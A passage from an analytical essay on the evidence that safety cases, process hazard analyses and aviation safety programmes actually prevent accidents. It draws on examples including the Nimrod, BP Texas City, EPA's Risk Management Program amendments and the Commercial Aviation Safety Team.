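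The ministry got a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, but the term "safety case" survived. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* keeps almost the same definition that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. The authority acknowledges in the manual that its own auditors found safety cases poorly defined and poorly understood, and that too often they collected evidence without a coherent argument connecting it. It responded by commissioning research and rewriting its rules. The auditors' findings concern the quality of the documents, so they don't show whether flying became safer after 2009.

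### Does the method invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent critic of safety cases, thinks the problem goes deeper than poor workmanship. She has set out her criticisms in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her objections. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to neglect evidence against it.

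An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will collect test results, calculations and years of trouble-free service. Almost any system has some of these, even a dangerous one, so the engineer can nearly always produce a respectable safety case. If the task were instead to find ways the system could kill people, the engineer would be more likely to ask what happens when fuel drips onto a hot duct.

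Leveson also worries that the regulators who check a safety case come to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversaries, according to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias.

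Ladkin's question matters because the objection is useful only if it is comparative. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another thread on the list, restates it as the claim that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety case regime than under one where they tick off specific precautions. Showing that safety cases contain bias doesn't establish this, since someone who has already made up their mind can also fill in a checklist. An engineer in the same thread reports that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he sees no systematic bias in the assessors he knows. This is some evidence against the claim, but he respects those assessors highly, which makes any bias hard for him to notice.

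The evidence that bias exists is less disputed. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have demonstrated that a safety case untainted by bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the criticism that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but they call confirmation bias a credible risk.

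Most defenders of safety cases blame poor practice. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, describes traps such as the "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers explain away a known defect because redesign would be too expensive, and a shortage of people who can both write a safety argument and challenge one. He and his colleague John McDermid advised writers of safety cases to argue that the risks are controlled, and to state where they are not, rather than claim that the system is safe.

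Defenders of safety cases can reasonably blame the Nimrod failure on poor practice. The Nimrod safety case was terrible work by any standard, and a careful reader could have spotted its defects before the crash, because four in ten hazards were still open. But Leveson's argument helps explain why so many people accepted it. Their belief that the Nimrod was safe came from its flying record, not from the safety case, and would probably have weakened any other kind of review too. Because the safety case was meant to argue for safety, it did nothing to challenge that belief. A controlled experiment would be more informative than further argument about one crash. Researchers could plant hazards in a design, ask some engineers to argue that it is safe and others to find what is wrong with it, and count the hazards each group finds.

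### What hazard analyses miss

One accident can't show how often hazard analysis fails. Chemical plants offer more cases, because US law has required many of them to carry out process hazard analyses since 1992. After a serious accident, the US Chemical Safety Board may investigate and compare the accident with the plant's earlier analysis. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) draws on such investigations to show what the plants' teams had left out.

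The safety consultancy Primatech describes a study of 68 incidents that the board had investigated. The federal process-safety rule covered the processes involved in only about 40% of them (roughly 27). It didn't require a hazard analysis for the other 41 or so. Some of those accidents may therefore reflect a missing analysis rather than a poor one. In a separate paper on missed accident scenarios, Primatech argues that teams can overlook a scenario for reasons other than the quality of their work.

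Some hazard analyses are still poor. A 2025 article published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists ten common oversights, one of which is to describe the consequence of a fault only as "potential overpressurization." That entry doesn't distinguish between a vessel slightly above its pressure limit, which might leak at a gasket, and one far above it, which might burst and kill everyone nearby. As with H73 on the Nimrod, the analysis lists the hazard, but nobody has worked out what it would do.

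Foresight failed more completely before two European accidents. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, and in 2005 a cloud of fuel vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England after a storage tank overflowed. *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues, 2012) calls these scenarios "atypical" because they deviated from what analysts normally expected. Neither site's safety report, the European counterpart of a safety case, included the scenario that occurred.

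An atypical accident can still have precedents. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Oien and colleagues, 2013) points out that the literature already described several similar events, which analysts could have found with a wider search. *Atypical major hazard scenarios and their inclusion in risk analysis* (Salzano, 2010) describes one way to do this. The analyst starts from a loss of containment, such as a spill, and maps every possible cause and consequence without first discarding those that seem improbable.

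Paltrinieri (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, considers even this reactive, because better hazard identification still can't anticipate events that nobody has experienced or has any information about. He proposes working on the background conditions that make atypical accidents more likely. But a depot that learns from an explosion elsewhere is still acting before it has one itself, and learning of this kind would have been enough to put both of these scenarios in the safety reports.

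### The accidents that didn't happen

All these studies start from accidents, so they can't show how many accidents hazard analysis prevented. Imagine two industries that each have 20 accidents:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that would happen without hazard analysis | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, foreseen by analysts | 90 | 10 |
| Foreseen and prevented | 80 | 0 |
| Foreseen but not prevented | 10 | 10 |
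| Not foreseen | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents that happen | 20 | 20 |

An investigator who studies only the accidents that happened will find that analysts missed half of them in both industries. Yet in industry A, analysts missed only a tenth of the potential accidents and their work prevented 80, while in industry B it prevented none. The Toulouse and Buncefield research examines two accidents that were chosen because the safety reports had left them out, so it is even more limited as a measure of failure.

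For a fairer test, researchers could collect hazard analyses from a few hundred plants, follow all the plants for several years, and check whether each leak or fire appeared in that plant's analysis beforehand. They could then measure foresight without waiting for a disaster. To find out whether the analyses prevented anything, they would also need similar plants that had no hazard analyses.

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found much less research on whether quantified risk assessment is valid than one would expect for such a widely used method. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) applies tests of reliability and validity to three examples: an analysis of accident data, the siting of a liquefied gas plant and the design of a safety system. The assessments passed these tests only under certain conditions.

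The failure frequency used in the calculation is one likely source of error. Analysts most often use a generic figure, according to *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006), a review of the frequencies behind Dutch land-use planning. Unless they adjust that figure, a corroded tank gets the same one as a new tank, much as military safety cases treated old aircraft as if they were newly designed.

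The dispute over good and bad practice comes up here too. In the introduction to a paper on quantified risk assessment, Alexander and colleagues observe that attempts to rebut criticism of the method rely on separating good assessments from bad ones, which is difficult.

A single site has too few major accidents to test such a calculation, but pooling data from many sites can provide enough. If 500 plants each claim a risk of one major accident in 10,000 years, together they should have about one every 20 years. Five in that time would show that the calculations were too optimistic as a group, since the chance of five or more would be about 0.4% if the figures were right.

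## Chemical plants: American process-safety rules

Researchers who start from accidents can't tell how many other accidents hazard analysis prevented. They can partly avoid this problem by studying American chemical plants and refineries. Since the 1990s, two federal programmes have required thousands of these sites to search for hazards, and one also collects accident reports.

Congress ordered both programmes in 1990, after a series of disasters, and assigned one to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) cites the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, and accidents at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in 1989, which killed 24, and an Arco chemical plant in 1990, which killed 17. OSHA's rules at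 the time dealt mainly with workers' routine exposure to chemicals and did little to prevent a large accidental release.

The resulting Process Safety Management standard covers any process that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical or flammable material, as well as the manufacture of explosives. A food warehouse with a large ammonia refrigeration system can therefore fall under the same rule as a refinery.

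The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which also protects people outside the plant. A company has to work out the worst release that could happen at its plant, plan for an emergency and send the agency a summary. The programme has three levels. Program 1, the lightest, covers processes whose worst release wouldn't reach the public and that have had no accident with off-site effects in the previous five years. Program 3 covers processes under OSHA's standard and those in certain industries, and its prevention rules are nearly identical to OSHA's. Program 2 is a simpler version of Program 3, often for smaller businesses.

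### A new pump

Suppose the managers of a resin plant want to raise output by fitting a larger feed pump to a water-cooled reactor. OSHA's standard would not treat replacing the old pump with an identical one as a change, but a larger pump triggers the management of change procedure. The company must write down the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the operating procedures it alters, and who has to authorise it.

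The engineers go back to the plant's hazard analysis to judge how the new pump would affect safety. A team that includes someone with experience of the process asks what would happen if the pump ran at full speed while the cooling failed. The relief valve can discharge 10 tonnes an hour. The old pump could deliver at most 8 tonnes an hour, but the new one can deliver 14, so the pressure could keep rising even with the valve fully open. The company decides to fit a larger valve and an automatic trip that stops the pump if the reactor gets too hot.

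Both devices now need regular inspection and testing, which the standard calls mechanical integrity. The company also has to rewrite the operating procedures, train the operators and carry out a safety review before start-up. The reviewers find that a contractor has left a manual valve closed beneath the new relief valve, which would have prevented the relief valve from releasing pressure.

Six months later, the temperature trip stops the pump. Nobody is hurt, but the standard requires an investigation of any incident that could have led to a catastrophic release. Investigators find debris blocking a strainer in the cooling-water line. Maintenance staff add the strainer to their inspection schedule, and the hazard analysis team will consider the incident at its next review. These reviews must take place at least every five years.

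The steps depend on one another. For example, analysts assume in the hazard analysis that the relief valve works, which stays true only if the company maintains the valve. A company can also fill out every form but still do each step badly.

### Fewer accidents, but fewer than whom?

OSHA forecast that its process-safety standard would cut risk by 80% in years six to ten, preventing 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, compared such expectations with the limited accident data then available and called the decrease "less than expected".

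However, the forecast was a poor measure of the standard's success, because a regulation could have worked quite well and still fallen far short of it. If 264 deaths were 80% of the total, OSHA must have expected about 330 deaths a year without the standard. The four recent American disasters it listed in the rule killed 51 people in about twenty months. Smaller accidents would add to that, but they seem unlikely to bring the total anywhere near 330 a year.

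The accident data came from the Risk Management Program. In 1999, 15,430 facilities reported 1,970 accidents over the previous five years. Elliott, one of the three authors, had found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries from 1995 to 1999. With about 394 accidents a year, chance alone would usually move the annual count up or down by about 20, so a fall of a quarter should have been detectable.

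These figures can't test the Risk Management Program, because plants didn't have to comply with it until June 1999. They are some evidence about OSHA's standard, which was already in force, but companies were reporting accidents from up to five years earlier, and managers may have forgotten or lost track of the older ones. Plants that had closed by 1999 wouldn't have reported at all. Both problems would make the early years look safer than they were and could hide a real decline in accidents.

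More recent counts are lower. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax the programme, gives figures for 2014 and 2023 that can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Period | Accidents a year | Facilities | Accidents per 100 facilities a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to June 1999 | 394 | 15,430 | 2.6 |
| 2014 | 147 | 12,396 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 81 | 11,510 | 0.7 |

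Taken at face value, the rate fell by more than 70% in about 25 years. But the number of facilities is only a rough measure of exposure, because a refinery and a small ammonia store count equally and the mix of facilities has changed. EPA also describes the totals of 147 and 81 in two ways, as covering all registered facilities and as covering Program 3 facilities alone. If the second description is right, the last two rates in the table are too low.

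The count also omits many accidents. Companies report their own accidents, and only those that involve listed chemicals and cause death, injury or other significant harm. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, was not on the programme's list, although it had destroyed the Toulouse factory twelve years earlier.

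Even if the decline is real, the rules may not have caused it. Injury rates have fallen across American industry since the 1990s, including at workplaces that neither programme covers, so better technology or other general changes may account for some of the decline. The Risk Management Program applies nationally, so there is no obvious group of similar plants outside it to compare. OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* acknowledges that major incidents have continued but describes the standard as effective, without offering a comparison to support that claim.

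The European record to the early 2000s was no more encouraging. Rosenthal and colleagues cite two analyses of the European Union's accident database. One found no significant reduction in the rate of major accidents over 10 to 20 years and no change in their average severity. The other found that the total number of accidents was roughly constant.

Rosenthal and colleagues saw two possible explanations: either better management doesn't prevent major accidents, or the regulations had failed to make companies manage safety well. They chose the second and suggested that many, perhaps most, firms lacked an effective system. They may be right, but they also point out that neither the European Union nor EPA had defined its requirements in a way that would show in advance whether a system was effective. Without such a definition, supporters of the regulations can blame any accident on poor practice,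 as some defenders of safety cases do.

### Can an audit find the dangerous plants?

An average facility in the early data had one reportable accident every 40 years, so its own record provides almost no evidence of whether its safety system works. Regulators would like an audit or a staff survey that could identify dangerous plants before they have an accident.

Surveys appear to work fairly well for everyday injuries, which are much more common. The average facility had about 158 employees and three recordable injuries a year, which was enough to measure. Rosenthal and colleagues describe work by Carder and Ragan, who surveyed staff at a small sample of 12 facilities, all from one company. The scores correlated strongly with injury rates over three years (the coefficient had an absolute value of 0.87), and employees' answers were more informative than managers'.

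In *Measures of safety management performance and attitudes to safety at major hazard sites* (1996), Hurst and colleagues used a safety audit and an attitude questionnaire at six chemical sites in four European countries. Neither set of results correlated robustly with the sites' recorded lost-time injuries or leaks. The researchers still claimed strong support for the questionnaire and described the injury and leak data as poor.

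Even with perfect reporting, the study would have had few leaks to analyze. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 major-hazard sites in Britain reported some 150 dangerous leaks a year, or one per site every eight years. At that rate, six sites together would have fewer than one leak a year, so the study could easily have failed to show that an audit was useful even if it was. The study gives no reason to trust audit scores, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

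Some researchers instead ask workers how many accidents they have had. This gives more data, but a worker's opinion of the company can influence both their rating of its safety management and the number of accidents they report, just as a manager's can. Companies that volunteer for safety studies may also be better than average. Results can be inconsistent too. Mearns and colleagues studied offshore installations belonging to 13 oil and gas companies and found that stronger management commitment was associated with fewer workers reporting accidents in the first year, but with more officially recorded dangerous occurrences in the second.

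*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott et al., 2008) matched American facilities' injury and illness records with their Risk Management Program accidents. It found no clear link between everyday injury rates and the risk of disaster, so injury rates may be a poor proxy for that risk.

The earlier averages help explain the result. A reportable process accident caused about one recordable injury on average. One such accident every 40 years adds 0.025 injuries a year to a total of about three, which is less than 1%, so a plant's risk of a process accident could double without visibly changing its injury rate.

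Rosenthal and colleagues proposed using case-control studies, a method from epidemiology, to find better predictors of accidents. Researchers would survey plants that have had accidents and similar plants that have not, and look for differences in how they manage safety. Accident investigations often lack this comparison. European officials, for example, found that management failures had contributed to more than 85% of reported major accidents, but this finding is much less informative if the same failures are equally common at accident-free plants.

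### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tower that separated light hydrocarbons when they overfilled it. Liquid escaped through the relief system into an old drum and stack that vented directly to the air. Vapour from the liquid ignited, and the explosion killed 15 contractors working in or near trailers that the company had placed close to the unit. About 180 other people were injured.

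According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. Three workers died in accidents there that year, so the rate was a poor measure even of deaths, let alone of the chance of an explosion. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

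OSHA's standard covered the unit, so BP was supposed to follow the same steps as the resin plant. Staff knew before the start-up that some instruments were faulty, and didn't carry out the required safety review. The tower had also run with abnormally high liquid levels or pressures in most of its start-ups over the previous five years, but managers hadn't investigated these as near misses. The drum had released flammable vapour several times since 1994. In 1992, OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but it dropped the citation in a settlement.

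BP therefore failed mostly by not acting on warnings, as with the Nimrod's hot duct. The injury rate made this worse because it gave senior managers a reason to think the refinery was improving. But one explosion can't show how often dangerous plants have good injury figures. Elliott and colleagues' comparison is more useful for that, and a lack of correlation means a low injury rate isn't a warning sign either.

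### Rules that require a plan

Process-safety rules are a form of management-based regulation. The government requires a firm to study its hazards and plan how to control them, but leaves many of the details to the firm. The federal pipeline safety regulator commissioned a 2018 US National Academies report on such rules, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

The committee concluded that no type of regulation is best for every hazard, and that the choice should depend on the nature of the problem and on what the industry and its regulator can do. It found limited evidence on preventing catastrophes, largely because they are rare, and warned against general claims that one approach is superior. Inspectors also need more expertise to enforce a rule that requires a plan.

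Researchers have found clearer effects where the outcome is common enough to measure every year. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring manufacturers to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Most of these laws let the firm decide whether to carry out its plan. Lori Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) compared changes at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases more than other plants did, and they were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The effect lasted up to six years.

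This is much better evidence than a national trend, because it has a comparison group and a record of each plant's earlier releases. It suggests that requiring managers to study a problem can change what they do, even without an order to act. But it may overstate the effect, since companies reported their own releases and could stop reporting once their use of a chemical fell below a threshold. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might come from the reporting threshold.

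Generalizing from pollution to explosions is also a large step. When a planner finds a way to use less solvent, managers can see the money it saves every month. If the planner recommends a larger relief valve, the company takes on a definite cost, and managers will probably never know whether the valve prevented anything.

Food safety is a somewhat closer comparison, because contamination can kill people and isn't visible in normal work. Under a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a producer identifies where contamination could occur and monitors those steps. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a rule requiring this of juice producers, starting with large ones in 2002. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule reduced illnesses from juice. But the rule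 also required producers to use a treatment that cuts the most dangerous germs by a factor of 100,000, and that treatment may have reduced illness more than the planning did. Similar federal rules for meat and poultry combined hazard plans with limits on salmonella, so the effect of planning is hard to isolate there too.

### The fight over the 2024 amendments

EPA has changed the requirements of its Risk Management Program three times in a decade. It added requirements in 2017, removed most of them in 2019 before they took effect, and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or weaken most of the 2024 additions. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September 2026. Unless EPA issues a final rule first, most of the 2024 requirements take effect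 on 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

The most expensive requirement concerns safer technology. Under the 2024 rule, all refineries and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes must look for safer alternatives, such as using a less toxic chemical or storing less of the hazardous one. Some must also assess whether the alternatives are practicable and adopt at least one protective measure, such as a blast wall, or an equivalent combination of measures. These are plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid for alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.

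The 2026 proposal would require only an initial study of alternatives, and only for new processes. EPA estimates that the full proposal would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. The agency describes the benefits as clearer rules and closer alignment with OSHA's standard, but its summary gives no dollar value for them. It also invites comment on its assumption that cheaper options bring smaller benefits, which implies that relaxing the rules could reduce safety.

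EPA did calculate how much accident damage the safer-technology measures would have to prevent to cover their cost. Accidents at the plants that would have to install them caused an average of $277.57 million in measured damage a year from 2014 to 2023. Installing the measures would cost $168.7 million a year, or about 60% of that damage. Including the cost of the required studies raises the figure to 75%. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that the measures would reduce damage by even half.

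This is a serious objection to the 2024 requirement, although the damage figure omits some harms that the agency couldn't price. A decade's average can also miss the worst accidents. A $5 billion disaster that happened once every 50 years on average would add $100 million a year to expected damage, but there would be an 82% chance of not seeing one in ten years.

EPA's argument from the plants' records is weaker. EPA points out that accidents in the programme fell from 2014 to 2023 and concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that these data predate the core provisions of the 2024 rule. The decline suggests that any new rule would have fewer accidents to prevent, but it can't show what proportion of them the rule would prevent.

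EPA also notes that about 72% of the 662 plants facing the strictest requirements had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. It treats the requirements as a burden on the accident-free plants without tangible benefit. But the 662 plants together had 184 accidents in that period, or 0.28 per plant. If all 662 had been equally dangerous, about 76% (e^(−0.28)) would still have had none. Five years without an accident is therefore poor evidence that a plant is safe.

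EPA would concentrate inspections on plants that have had accidents and use enforcement to demand safer technology where needed, instead of imposing a general requirement. This would keep the basic hazard analyses but make part of the programme more reactive. The agency argues that past accidents are among the best predictors of future ones, and that swapping chemicals or redesigning a process can introduce new hazards. Both points are reasonable, but inspections that follow an accident can't prevent a plant's first one, and some of the inspected plants would have had fewer accidents afterwards anyway, through regression to the mean.

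New Jersey already had similar rules on safer technology, but it has had too few accidents to help settle the dispute. In 2019 EPA compared accident rates there with national rates, found that New Jersey's were no lower, and concluded partly on that basis that a national version probably wouldn't work. In 2022 it decided that the state's record in the relevant industries, between zero and two accidents a year, was too small to support any conclusion. Even a large effect would be hard to detect in such a record. At one accident a year, a rule that halved the risk would leave about five accidents in a decade instead of ten, but a rule that did nothing would still have a 7% chance of producing five or fewer.

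## Airlines: shared flight data and mandatory safety management systems

Airlines have far more opportunities for accidents than New Jersey's chemical plants, so even very rare crashes add up to a usable safety record. American airlines' record improved greatly in the decade after 1997, and much of the credit usually goes to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary partnership of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions. For most of its first decade, the team worked from past crashes. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), published by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, nevertheless describes the team as a step beyond examining accident data and towards detecting risks before accidents occur.

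The team was formed in response to crashes. An article in AeroSafety World (2007) by an FAA analyst who took part in the team's work counts 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines from July 1994 to January 1997, with 841 deaths. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Traffic was growing, so even a constant accident rate would have meant more crashes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, estimated that unless the rate fell, fatal commercial accidents would rise from about six a year to nine by 2007.

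### From crash reports to a cockpit warning

The team first listed every accident from 1987 to 1996 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and assigned each to a single type. One of the deadliest types was controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots unintentionally fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. According to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, such accidents killed 2,396 of the 7,484 people who died in airline accidents worldwide in those years.

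American airlines already had a better record than most on this type of accident. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an early account by Bozin, the airline association's head of safety, attributes this partly to complete radar coverage and to an older generation of ground warnings that the law already required. With fewer American crashes to study, the team also had to study foreign ones.

In 1997 it asked a group of specialists to analyse ten well-documented crashes from several countries. They wrote out the sequence of events in each crash, marked every point where someone had made a mistake or failed to act, and proposed ways to prevent it. They produced 106 possible measures, each with a score for its likely effectiveness. A second group then asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and acceptable to the public, and whether the industry could introduce it in time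 without lengthy rule-making. This group reduced the list to eight projects with named organisations, deadlines and costs.

The most important measure was a terrain awareness and warning system. Older equipment measured an aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. The new system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew earlier. The industry's safety agenda of December 1997 had already called for its installation, and the specialists' analysis gave airlines and the FAA a shared reason to pay for it. According to FlightGlobal, more than 6,000 US-registered aircraft had the system three years into the ten-year plan. The FAA also made it compulsory, with a 2005 deadline for existing aircraft.

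There is good evidence that it worked. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that only 5% of the world's commercial jets lacked the system, but that these jets had all eight of the accidents of this type that it counted. If the system made no difference and those jets made 5% of flights, the chance of that would be about 1 in 25 billion (0.05^8). This calculation overstates the evidence, because the jets without the system were probably older and flew to worse-equipped airports, and there were more of them when some of the eight accidents happened. But even if these factors alone would have given them half of all such accidents, the chance of their having all eight would be only 1 in 256.

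AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever had such an accident. That record ended in 2010, when an Airblue flight hit hills near Islamabad despite repeated terrain warnings in the cockpit, killing 152 people.

### How the team scored its own work

Separate groups studied approach and landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and collisions on runways. Together they proposed over 900 measures. To choose between them, a permanent group of analysts gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how likely each measure would have been to prevent it. In simplified form, the share of past risk that a measure removes is

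a × (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

where s is the severity of each accident, e is the estimated chance that the measure would have prevented it, and a is the share of the fleet that has adopted the measure.

Suppose a record contains two accidents, one that killed everyone on board (severity 1) and one that killed half (severity 0.5). Suppose also that experts think a new warning would have had an 80% chance of preventing the first and no chance of preventing the second. If 90% of aircraft have the warning, it removes 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.5, or 48%, of the risk.

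The Commercial Aviation Safety Team calls this kind of total "fatality risk" and expresses it in full planeloads of people. It can differ a good deal from the number of accidents. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents, equivalent to only 13.9 full planeloads, because most of the accidents killed few or none of the people on board.

This method let the team compare very different measures and reject those that cost a lot for little extra safety. The team could also report progress without waiting for crashes. But the result depends on experts' estimates of e, and it doesn't account for kinds of accident that hadn't yet happened, so a measure that introduced a new hazard would still score well.

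### The 83% figure

In 2009 the team won the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, for its work up to 2008. NASA, a member of the team, quotes the nomination, in which the airlines' trade association wrote that the team was "proud to report" an 83% reduction in the risk of fatal commercial accidents. The claim therefore comes from the team itself. The FAA repeats it as a fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, and SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* as a fall in the fatality rate by 2007. Several similar figures are also in circulation, and they measure different things:

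| Figure | What fell | Period | Observed or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Fatality risk, through the team's measures | By the end of the 2007 fiscal year | Modelled |
| 74% | Fatality risk, through the team's measures | By 2020 | Modelled |
| 82% | Fatal accidents per departure, five-year average | 1996 to 2007 | Observed |
| 83% | "Fatality risk" or "fatality rate" | 1998 to 2008, or by 2007 | Unclear |

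The 2007 article in AeroSafety World treats the modelled 73% as the actual decline in the risk of fatal accidents. The basis for the 83% is less clear. UPI (2009) reported that no airline passengers had died in accidents in 2007 or 2008, so comparing single years would have shown a fall of almost 100%. The team must have averaged over several years or used its model. There was already confusion in 2000, when GAO found that the FAA, its parent department and the initiative the team belonged to hadn't agreed on how to measure progress towards the 80% goal.

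The observed 82% fall is the best figure to test, and it is very unlikely to be just luck after a bad run. ALPA's *Safer Skies* (2003), a pilots' union article, reports that the FAA counted 16 fatal accidents in fiscal years 1994 to 1996. At that rate there would be about 27 in five years, and an 82% fall would leave about five. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of five or fewer would be less than one in a million. Even if the true starting rate was 30% lower, the probability would be about 1 in 5,000, and growing traffic makes it lower still. Unlike most of the evidence from oil platforms and chemical plants, this is a large fall in actual disasters.

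Regression to the mean is a bigger problem for a measure based on deaths. The 841 deaths in those 30 months were nearly half of all commercial aviation deaths that GAO counted from 1988 to 1997, but its figures don't show an unusual number of fatal accidents in 1994 to 1996. The bad luck was mainly in how many people each crash killed. A percentage reduction in deaths measured from those years would therefore overstate the improvement in safety.

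It's much harder to say how much of the fall the team caused. The FAA also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Pilots had been improving too. Scientific American reports a study in which mishaps due to pilot error fell from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 8.5 in 1998–2002. Those linked to poor interaction between crew members fell by about two-thirds. Airlines had spent years training crews to communicate better, and much of the drop in pilot-error mishaps must have come before the team's projects could have had any effect.

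Flying was also becoming safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has calculated the risk per passenger boarding, which allows for growth in traffic. MIT News and MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* give his results:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
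| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The worldwide risk roughly halved between the second and third rows of the table. If other improvements would also have halved the American risk, the team's measures must have cut the remaining risk by about 64% to produce the observed fall of 82%. That is less than the 73% in the team's model, but still a large reduction. The 64% may be too low, because China and other countries adopted some of the team's measures, which contributed to the worldwide fall. It may instead be too high, because American airlines might have improved faster than the rest of the world even without the measures.

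GAO warned at the time that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any one measure worked, and recommended more specific indicators. Only one of the five groups that had begun introducing measures had developed one. The terrain warning is an exception among the team's measures because aircraft with it and aircraft without it differed so clearly in one type of accident.

The team estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year by reducing accidents. Even a fifth of those savings would cover the full cost in about four years, so the team's case doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

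American airlines have since kept most of this gain. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, none had an accident that killed more than one passenger until the collision over Washington in January 2025. Worldwide, however, ICAO counted 44% more accidents in 2024 than in 2023, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The rate rose a little less, from 1.87 to 2.56 accidents per million departures, because there were more flights. Most of these accidents killed nobody, and some increase was likely because 2023 had been an unusually good year. Airline industry data for 2025 show small improvements.

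### Pooling flight data

In the late 1990s, several airlines were already analysing their own flight recordings and collecting voluntary reports from staff. But a single airline might see a problem only once or twice, and analysts who wanted to search several databases at once could spend hours or days refining a single question. The team therefore created a shared system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which began about 2008. By 2018 it received data from operators that accounted for 99% of US air carrier operations. The data are confidential, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people for honest mistakes they report.

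In 2017, an airline crew told the FAA that they had landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because flooding in an electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had feared punishment, they might have kept quiet, and the next crew might have made the same mistake with another aircraft in the way.

Analysts also used the pooled data to check the terrain warning system. Pilots reported that it sometimes sounded when they were in no danger, and some had begun to take it less seriously. Analysts worked out which conditions caused the false alarms, the team adopted two measures to reduce them, and reports of such alarms fell. The industry made this correction without waiting for a crash, and it is the clearest anticipatory success in the team's history. However, the number of reports may not exactly match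 the number of false alarms, and nobody can say how many crashes the correction prevented.

Pooled data can't explain much of the 83%, because the shared system was only starting when that period ended. The FAA said in 2018 that the team's members had adopted more than 100 measures, of which the last 22 were based on the system's data. Most of the others came from studies of accidents. The runway collision group, which followed the groups on terrain, landing and loss of control, was the first to begin a planned move towards analysing incidents. GAO had warned in 2000 that the causes of past accidents might not fully predict future ones.

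The team's main success was largely reactive, by the definitions in the forklift warehouse example. It studied crashes thoroughly and applied the lessons to thousands of aircraft that hadn't crashed. It was also unusually quick to learn from other countries' accidents. In the past few years, the industry has merged the team into a broader US Aviation Safety Team (USAST). The new team's stated aims include moving towards a "more proactive and predictive environment", so its founders evidently think this move is still incomplete.

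### Which near misses airlines learn from

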